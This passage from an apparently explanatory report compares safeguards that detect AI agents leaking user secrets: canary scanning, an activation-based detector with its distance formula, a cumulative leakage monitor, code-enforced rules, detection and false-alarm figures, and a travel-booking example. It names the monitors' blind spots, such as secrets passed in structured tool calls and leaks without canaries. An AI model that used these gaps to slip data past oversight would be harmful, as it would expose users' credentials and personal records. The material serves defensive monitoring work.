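The scanner detected 99% of leaked canaries in a small test. But on a broader set of attacks from public benchmarks, canary scanning alone detected only 30%, because it misses any leak without a recognisable canary. Canaries also suit credentials better than personal data. If the agent sent out Ana's hospital note, for example, the scanner would not detect the leak.

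### Detection from internal activity

The prototype's second detector works before the model has written anything. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. The detector reads the last quarter of the layers at the end of the prompt, where the activations can reflect both the secret and the latest request. It compares them with the activations from 500 harmless prompts. For each layer, the distance from normal is

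*D* = √( Σ (*zᵢ* − *μᵢ*)² / (*σᵢ*² + *λ*) ),

where *zᵢ* is one of the numbers, *μᵢ* and *σᵢ*² are its mean and variance in harmless prompts, and *λ* is a small constant that keeps the division stable. A small neural network then combines the distances into a decision. Because this detector does not depend on the wording of the answer, it can catch leaks that a text scanner would not recognise.

A third monitor adds up the estimated leakage over a whole conversation to catch secrets that leak a little at a time. It detected 90% of 50 synthetic conversations with gradual leaks, with no false blocks. The main test used single requests, with 1,000 harmless prompts to measure false alarms.

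| Detectors in use | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Canary scan only | 30% | 0% |
| Activation detector only | 88% | 1.5% |
| Everything except the activation detector | 71% | 0.8% |
| The whole prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the whole prototype would raise about 190 false alarms for each attack it caught. Anyone investigating them would soon tire of them, as users do of permission prompts.

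The prototype also does not cover secrets that an agent passes in structured tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot, because many agents use credentials mainly in those calls. If Ana's agent had her card number, it would probably send it to the airline this way. The prototype does not cover a dishonest model supplier either. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so the travel company could do it with an open model on its own machines but not with most hosted models.

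### Comparison with rules enforced by code

| Safeguard | What it catches best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | A purchase or message the user does not want | Habit, haste or missing facts |
| A reviewing model | Actions that look dangerous or exceed a stated limit | Unstated limits and misread consent |
| Canary tokens | Leaks of credentials | Leaks that involve no canary |
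| An activation detector | Attempts to extract credentials, before the model answers | False alarms, and secrets in tool calls |
| A fixed rule in code | Every action that the code can identify as breaking the rule | Harm that the rule permits, and legitimate work that it blocks |

Hossain and colleagues tested a rule of this last kind. Their program recorded which data each file came from, and blocked any action that broke the user's policy or that it could not trace. With two small open models, it cut attack runs that ended in a forbidden action from 110 to 13 out of 240, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240. But in a test where the program received incomplete records, the completion rate dropped to 76.7%, because the program blocked many actions it could not trace.

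The harm from a missed case depends on what the safeguard protects. If the agent makes 20 typing errors in Ana's emails and a checker finds 94% of them, about one error remains, and she can correct it. If attackers make 20 independent attempts to get her card number and a detector stops each with 94% probability, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. The harm from typing errors is proportional to the number missed, but the first leak of a card number does nearly all the damage because the thief then has the whole number. Ana can cancel the card after a leak, but she cannot recover a copied passport scan.

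Code should therefore enforce any limit that Ana can state exactly. A spending cap holds even if she is tired and the reviewing model is mistaken. The cap does not stop the agent from choosing a poor flight within budget, so the agent should still ask her to approve the flight. She is more likely to read that request if she has not already clicked through 50 others.
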